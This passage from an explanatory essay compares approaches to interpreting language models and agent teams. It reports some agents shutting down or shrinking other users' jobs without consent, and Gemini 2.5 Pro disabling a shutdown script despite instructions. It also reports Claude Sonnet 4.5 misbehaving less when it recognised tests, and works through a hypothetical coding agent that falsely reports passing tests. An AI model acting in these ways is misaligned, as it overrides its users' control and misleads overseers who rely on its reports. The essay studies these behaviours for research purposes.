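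The agents in those teams all worked towards one goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person while drawing on a shared resource. The study used up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios. In each scenario, it compared a team of these agents to a single coordinator agent that served everyone.

In the four kinds of scenario, researchers shared a computing budget, programmers competed to merge their fixes before a deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups of people placed joint orders or bookings. The table gives results for two Claude models in the first three kinds, using teams whose agents could communicate.

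| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The budget and queue figures are shares of the best achievable value. The clinic figures are the share of cases in which the urgent patient got a timely appointment and the clinic rebooked the patient who lost theirs. In the joint orders, coordinators honoured one person's special request about twice as often as teams did.

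The coordinator's advantage comes partly from having everyone's requests in one place. But the causes of failure and the remedies both differed between settings.

With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents shut down or shrank other people's jobs without consent 4 to 7 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Adding a lead to rank jobs by value helped Claude teams of four and eight outperform the coordinator, but teams of sixteen still did not.

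At the clinic, agents often had the information they needed but failed to act on it. In the scenarios that spread a patient's details over several calls, at least one agent eventually had all the relevant facts in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 teams missed. In matched runs, Opus 5 teams successfully booked 81.0% of patients when their agents could not message each other and 69.5% when they could. The best remedy was instructing agents to book a same-day visit, act on news from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call. This raised success to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5. The coordinators, which did not have these instructions, had much lower success rates.

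Timing caused much of the trouble with joint orders. The special request was almost always sent to the agent that placed the order, but it reached that agent's context before the order went through in only 47 to 67% of cases. Putting a lead agent in charge of checkout helped no more than rerunning the failed cases. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed cases, compared with 46% for a plain rerun.

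### Could tests of one agent have predicted this?

A single agent's safety score on the sepsis task would have predicted its team's score poorly. A small gap between single-agent and team scores on one task also would not have guaranteed a small gap on another, as Mythos Preview's results show.

Accurately measuring one agent's behavior may not be enough to predict what a group will do. Suppose nine agents each send one request to either of two services, one that can handle six requests and one that can handle three. Tests show that an agent picks the larger service two-thirds of the time. If the agents choose independently, an average of 7.9 requests succeed. If all nine always choose alike, the average is only 5, because six succeed two-thirds of the time and three succeed otherwise. Testing one agent gives the same result in both cases.

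*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a real effect of this kind. In its experiments, each agent's prompt included a random number, and the nine agents in a group had either the same number or different ones. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts. In two models, the agents also chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both conditions, but groups whose members had different numbers completed more requests.

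A reductionist can correctly reply that every one of these effects still operates through individual models. The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams had separate contexts and influenced each other only through messages and shared files. Anyone who knew the weights, the prompts, the random choices and the time at which each message arrived could reproduce a run exactly. The most successful remedies also often worked by changing what individual agents read or were free to do. This reply rules out strong emergence. But some of the facts needed to reproduce a run, such as who received which module and when a message arrived, are about how the agents were arranged, and studying one agent in isolation would not reveal them. Simon had this situation in mind when he said that a reductionist in principle may be a holist in practice.

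Better tests of one agent could still predict more. A developer could give an agent a single coder's module and instructions, simulate the rest of the team, and see whether the agent checks the finished program. This should reveal whether it tends to stay within its assigned task. A test with two agents and a delayed message could expose the checkout problem without a group of sixteen. Neither test is likely to show how participation falls as teams grow, because that requires testing teams of several sizes.

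Both studies of teams relied on transcripts, actions and results, and neither examined activity inside the models. Researchers do not yet know whether an agent that leaves a problem to others on its team differs internally from one working alone, as a misaligned model differs from the model it came from.

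## How should an investigator choose which level to study?

An investigator who wants to know why an agent left a problem to its teammates could start with the agent's neurons, its overall pattern of activity, its instructions, or the messages between agents. Researchers disagree about where to start, partly because they want explanations for different purposes.

### Starting from the parts

In 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues argued in *Zoom In* for starting with the smallest parts. Most interpretability research at the time looked for a simple explanation of a whole network. *Zoom In* instead proposed an approach modelled on cell biology, in which researchers would study individual neurons and even individual weights. Its three claims are that features are the basic units of a network, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different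 models. If the third claim is true, what researchers learn about one network, such as how its curve detectors work, will help them understand others.

*Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares a network to a compiled program, which a computer can run but which no longer has the names and comments that made it readable. The weights correspond to the program's instructions, so an engineer who could read all the weights would miss no part of the network's computation.

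This approach is also good at finding mechanisms that few people would have thought to look for, such as confidence neurons. Someone who searches a network for honesty will probably find something that resembles it, but won't find a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) reply in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that part-first researchers also make assumptions when they choose which components to examine, which inputs to use, and what counts as a response. Neuroscientists once hoped that a complete map of the brain's connections would lead to explanations of thought, but Vilas and colleagues cite a verdict that such projects "overpromised and underdelivered". They also point out that part-first researchers usually begin with small problems in small networks, with no guarantee that their methods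 will work on large ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, go further, recommending that investigators assume the part-first programme will fail. One of their arguments is that a model can't be fully compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph captured everything the model does, someone could build a far smaller model that did the same. Short explanations must therefore leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

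This is a good argument against hoping for a short explanation of a whole model, but it is weaker against explanations of single behaviours. A two-sentence account of induction heads helps predict how a model will continue repeated text, even though it isn't expected to replace the model. The argument also applies to whole-model descriptions, since a single direction representing honesty is an even shorter summary than most circuits.

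The other argument is about results. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 DeepMind study in which researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Those components did worse when the format of the question changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from over a decade of such work "roughly nonexistent". They wrote this in May 2025, before OpenAI used sparse-autoencoder features to explain and detect emergent misalignment, so it is no longer a fair summary. Their complaint that the work is slow and covers little of any large model is harder to answer.

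### Starting from the whole

Hendrycks had already helped to develop an alternative in *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and leaves aside the connections that produce them. The idea comes from a debate in neuroscience. The Sherringtonian view explains thought by the connections between particular neurons, while the Hopfieldian view explains it by patterns of activity across populations of neurons. Zou and colleagues think the Sherringtonian view has explained simple mechanisms well and the Hopfieldian view is more promising for complex ones.

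As *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) explains, the method has two steps, reading and control. To find a direction for honesty, a researcher can run a model on the same material under two instructions, one to be honest and one to lie, and record its activity each time. In the simplest version, the direction is the average difference between the two:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

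where $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the activity on example $i$ under the honest and dishonest instructions. To read a new answer, the researcher computes $v \cdot h$, which is high when the activity resembles the honest runs. To control the model, they add a multiple of $v$ to its activity. By making a model more honest with such methods, and without any labelled examples, Zou and colleagues raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points. (TruthfulQA is a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions.)

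A researcher can do all this without knowing which heads or neurons are involved. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare this approach to meteorology, where nobody forecasts the weather by following every molecule. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate the pressure, temperature and wind in each one, so the comparison supports a well-chosen level between the smallest parts and the whole, which could turn out to be circuits.

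Zou and colleagues also point out that some networks keep working after researchers remove entire layers, which they call incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. That conclusion is too strong, because a circuit with backup heads can also keep working without its main ones, an effect known as self-repair.

Starting from the whole has a different weakness. The direction will include anything that differs between the two sets of runs. If an instruction to lie also makes the model write like a villain, the direction will mix dishonesty with villainy, and steering along it may make the model more honest, more polite or both. The direction alone also doesn't show which components produce it.

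A researcher who has found a direction can then ask which components produce it. Haseeb and Tahir, for example, began with a direction for misalignment and traced it to a few attention heads. The two approaches are easier to combine in practice than the dispute between their supporters suggests.

### Starting from a task

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) argues that researchers should pick an important problem and use the simplest method that solves it, at whatever level of analysis. The team aims to make future models safe, so it measures its progress on proxy tasks, stand-ins that researchers can test on current models.

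The team reached this view after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had judged them by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activity, which turned out to be a poor guide to whether they were useful. Testing them on specific tasks was more informative. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. The autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had been looking for, which fits the argument for starting from the parts. When researchers already knew what they wanted to study, a dataset built for that purpose worked better.

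In one of the team's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal. The model learned that it would shut down if it asked for the next problem, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. They then rewrote the prompt to give shutdown priority over everything else, and the model always complied. They ended the investigation there, without examining the model's internals.

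In another example, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of the company's usual alignment tests because it had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction representing this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

Some researchers worry about what this approach leaves out. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that judging interpretability against methods that need fewer resources favors work that improves a score, whether or not anyone understands the model better.

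Google DeepMind partly answers this by counting a successful prediction as a task, and by allowing a period of free exploration, ideally about two weeks. But the Anthropic group behind the Sonnet 4.5 project says it began when somebody wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Another of the group's projects went on for a month or two before it had a clear goal. Strictly requiring a task at the start might have prevented both projects.

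A solved task can also leave the cause uncertain. The Gemini result supports the confusion explanation, but the model would have behaved the same way if it had complied because the new wording made it suspect a test. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by trying different wordings or measuring the model's awareness of being tested.

### Working at several levels at once

Vilas and colleagues recommend using each level to limit the possible explanations at the others. They add a fourth level to Marr's three, for the basic operations an algorithm uses, and apply the scheme to recalling facts such as the capital of France.

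1. At the computational level, the model receives a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital", and must supply the missing attribute.
2. A candidate algorithm raises the scores of attributes linked to the subject and of attributes linked to the relation, adds them up, and picks the highest.
3. The basic operation is a lookup, in which a pattern in the input triggers the output of associated information.
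4. The MLP blocks or attention heads carry out the lookup.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "France" adds 3 points each to "Paris" and "euro", while "capital" adds 2 points each to "Paris" and "London". "Paris" then has the highest score, 5. If this algorithm is right, replacing the signal from "France" with an average should leave "Paris" and "London" with about the same score. This gives the investigator something specific to look for in the components. If the two scores aren't close, the algorithm needs revising.

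Knowing only where something happens is much less useful than also knowing how it happens. Vilas and colleagues describe work that located factual information in the middle MLP blocks of a GPT model, but changing those blocks did not edit the facts as expected. They suggest that working out the algorithm might have shown what the blocks contributed. In speech research, too, scientists had long known which brain circuits were involved, but understood them better only after proposing the steps that speech processing requires.

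Similarly, He and colleagues argue for studying networks at several levels, with different tools for each. This approach has the obvious drawback of taking a lot of work. Vilas and colleagues accept that a sketch with gaps can still be useful, but their framework has no rule for which level to begin with or when to stop. An investigator can also easily write down explanations at four levels that fit together if nobody tests them, so Vilas and colleagues ask for severe tests, meaning experiments that would probably expose a wrong explanation.

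### A microprocessor running Donkey Kong

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) offers a way to compare these positions on a system whose workings people already know. Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. The chip has 3,510 transistors of the kind they studied. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its "behaviours".

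Engineers understand this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that control the other parts. Registers hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit operates on them. The arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would recover any of this.

| Method | What it suggested | What engineers know |
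|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring | There are several types of transistor | There is one physical type, used in different positions |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | Some transistors are specific to one game | They perform simple functions, such as parts of an adder |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the last pixel drawn | Some transistors are tuned to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
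| Predicting one region's activity from another's past activity | Two parts of the decoder communicate during Donkey Kong | They work independently |
| Reducing all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns track the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but explain little about the computation |

Disabling 1,565 of the transistors made no difference to any game. Another 1,560 were necessary for all three games, 200 for two and 186 for only one. (These counts add up to one more than the total number of transistors.) A researcher could easily have mistaken a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong for one dedicated to that game.

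The experiment's design helps explain that mistake. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor by fixing it "on", which replaces its signal with a particular value, as zeroing a neuron does. They counted a game as working if it drew its first frame, so they tested only how the games start up. They also disabled transistors one at a time, which could not reveal interactions between them.

Mapping the chip's complete wiring and removing thousands of transistors one at a time did not reveal its adders or registers, which is awkward for people who start from the parts. The six patterns found in the activity of all the transistors at once did not reveal them either. Adders and registers, the parts that make the chip understandable, lie between the single transistor and the whole chip.

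A task-first investigator who wanted to stop only one game might have succeeded by disabling one of the 186 transistors specific to a single game. But Jonas and Kording warn that this finding is unlikely to carry over to other games, so disabling the transistor might also have broken a game that nobody had tested.

The study gives some support to working at several levels. Jonas and Kording think better theories would have helped, because someone who knew that processors have adders could have searched for one. But they did not try this, and they knew about adders only because engineers had designed the chip. Nobody has a list of the components to look for in language models, although induction heads and name movers are a start.

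### Does the comparison hold for language models?

Complete access to a system is not enough to understand it. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists reasons why artificial networks are easier to study than brains, the first being that researchers can record every neuron on as many inputs as they like. They can also change any part of a network exactly. But Jonas and Kording had equally complete access to the chip, since their simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second and allowed any manipulation.

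The study mainly lacked a good contrast. The games are complicated programs that differ in many ways, whereas an interpretability researcher would normally use activation patching with two inputs that differ in one respect. On the chip, that would mean running one program that adds 2 and 3 and another that adds 2 and 4, then copying a register's value from the second run into the first. If the answer changed from 5 to 6, the register would be carrying the second number. Jonas and Kording say they would have learned far more from disabling transistors if they had controlled which code the chip was running. The study is therefore much stronger evidence against crude experiments than against activation patching.

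Another important difference is that the code that distinguished the three games came from outside the chip. The same transistors ran all three, so none could have been dedicated to Donkey Kong. A language model's abilities are in its weights, so it can have specialised parts, and Li and Subramani's neuron circuits did matter much more to their own task than to others. But an agent's instructions reach it through the prompt, as a game's code reaches the chip. Someone who searches the weights for the reason an agent pursued a particular goal may miss it, because it may be in the prompt.

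Jonas and Kording could also check every result against the chip's design. Vilas and colleagues recommend testing interpretability methods in the same way, on systems whose workings people already know. Transformers compiled from known programs make this possible, though they are much simpler than trained models.

### A procedure for choosing

None of the four approaches is reliable alone, but an investigator can combine them. The task determines what needs explaining. Easy observations of the whole system can help the investigator decide where to begin, and experiments on the parts test the explanation. Hu and colleagues offer principles for moving between levels, which they intend researchers to apply repeatedly rather than as a checklist. The following procedure combines these principles with Simon's and Craver's ideas about hierarchy.

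1. **State the behaviour.** Define it precisely enough to count, and find a similar case in which it doesn't occur.
2. **Choose a unit as a hypothesis.** Write down in advance what result would count against it. Consider how the measurement itself could have produced the expected result, as zeroing a neuron or using only one dataset can.
3. **Check the levels directly above and below.** Change the unit's surroundings and see whether the behaviour changes. Then divide the unit and see whether one piece does all the work.
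4. **Test use, then role.** Change the information in the unit to find out whether the model uses it. Then predict a specific effect that would follow from the proposed role but not from a rival one.
5. **Test for interactions.** Change the important parts separately and together.
6. **Change the conditions.** Repeat the tests with new wording, new tasks and, if possible, another training run or model.
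7. **Move when a test fails.** Go up one level or down one level, and start again from step 2.

Checking only the neighbouring levels keeps the work manageable. In a nearly decomposable system, details two levels down affect the behaviour mainly through totals or averages, so the investigator can usually leave them until later. "Above" and "below" have Craver's meaning, so the level above an attention head is the circuit it belongs to that produces this behaviour, not the next layer.

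Whether the investigator should move up or down a level depends on which test failed. If the behaviour changes with the surroundings in a way that the unit's own description can't predict, the investigator should move up. If two cases look the same at the current level and have the same surroundings but turn out differently, the description must be leaving out a detail at a lower level.

When an explanation fails under new conditions, the reason is harder to identify. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same during training and across models of different sizes, but different components carried it out. An investigator who had named particular heads should then describe their roles instead. But if the algorithm itself changes with the wording of the prompt, there may be two mechanisms, and the investigator has to study a lower level to tell them apart.

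| Question | Where to start | Sign of a wrong level |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the model choose this word? | A circuit of heads and neurons | The explanation fails when someone rewords the prompt |
| Does the model register a fact or have a trait? | A direction in its activity | The direction is easy to read, but changing it has no effect |
| What could a developer remove to stop an ability? | Neurons or features | The ability survives, or unrelated abilities suffer |
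| Why did an agent go wrong on a long task? | Its transcript and instructions | Changing the instructions makes no difference |
| Why does a team do worse than one agent? | Roles, messages and timing | One agent with the same role and information fails in the same way |

### A hypothetical agent that misreports its tests

The following case and its numbers are hypothetical. A coding agent has to fix a bug, run the project's tests and report the result. In 60 of the 200 runs that ended with at least one test still failing, the agent reported that all the tests had passed.

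Google DeepMind suggests questions about faked tests as a natural setting for studying lies, but cautions that researchers must first show that the examples involve something like deception. The investigator therefore sorts the 60 reports by what the agent had seen. In 20, the agent never ran the tests. In 16, it ran them, but the tool cut off the output before the failure message. In the other 24, the failure message was in its context and it reported success anyway.

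These are different behaviours. The 16 cases with missing output need a better tool, and looking for dishonesty in the agent's neurons would be pointless there. In the 20 cases without a test run, the investigator would need to find out why the agent skipped a step. They decide to study the remaining group and set up 200 new runs in which the failure message is always visible. The agent reports success in 50 of them (25%).

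The easiest hypothesis to test is that the cause is in the agent's surroundings. The agent works in a team, and its instructions say not to finish until every test passes, so it has no permitted way to report a failure. A teammate has also sent a message saying that the tests pass, which was true before the latest edit. The investigator changes one of these at a time and runs each version 200 times. The columns show three possible outcomes.

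| Change | Instructions are the cause | Teammate is the cause | Neither is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Instructions allow an honest report of failure | 3% | 23% | 26% |
| Teammate's message removed | 24% | 2% | 23% |

With 200 runs for each version, a difference of less than about 9 percentage points could easily be due to chance. In the first two outcomes, the false reports almost disappear although the model is the same and the failure message is still visible. The investigator should therefore study a higher level, which is the agent's instructions in one case and the team in the other. At the team level, they might ask who is responsible for the final check and whether messages arrive out of date. Studying this agent alone would not answer those questions.

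In the third outcome, the investigator looks inside the model. They make pairs of transcripts that are identical except that one test fails in one log and passes in the other. They find the direction in the model's activations that separates the two at the point where the agent begins its report, then measure activations along that direction in the runs with false reports.

If the activity there shows no sign of a failure, the information never reached the report, and the next step is to find where it was lost. If the activity does show the failure, the investigator changes that activity and checks whether the report changes. If strengthening the signal makes the agent report honestly, and replacing it with the signal for a pass makes honest runs claim success, then the signal affects the report but sometimes has too little influence. The investigator can continue at this level by looking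 for whatever outweighs it.

Investigators should move down to circuits if, when the agent writes that all tests passed, the model contains a clear signal that one failed, and changing that signal has no effect on the report. In that case, the model has the information but seems to base the report on something else.

To find it, the investigator patches attention heads between the two kinds of transcript. If removing any one head does little, they can remove the main ones first and then test the rest, as in conditional co-ablation. Suppose they find a few heads that copy whichever status is most common in the log. In a log with 46 passing tests and one failure, these heads would copy "passed".

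An investigator can test this explanation without examining the model's internals. If it is right, the agent should make more false reports when the log contains more passing tests, even if the number of failures stays the same. If the rate of false reports rose from 4% with two passing tests to 38% with a hundred, that would be good evidence for the mechanism and would suggest that the agent misread the log rather than lied. If the rate didn't change, the explanation would be wrong, no matter how well the patching had worked.

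The investigator still has to check whether false reports are just as common with testing tools that print only a total, such as "46 passed, 1 failed". That output has no repeated words to count, so if they are, the copying heads explain at most part of the problem. If the agent also hides failed backups or missed deadlines, a circuit that reads test logs is too low a level. The investigator should then return to the whole model and look for a general trait, as OpenAI's researchers did with the toxic persona.

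How far an investigator should go depends on what the answer is for. A developer who only needs accurate test results could skip the investigation and make the testing tool attach its own output to every report. That would work whatever causes the agent to misreport results, but the developer would not learn whether the agent also misreports things that no tool can check.
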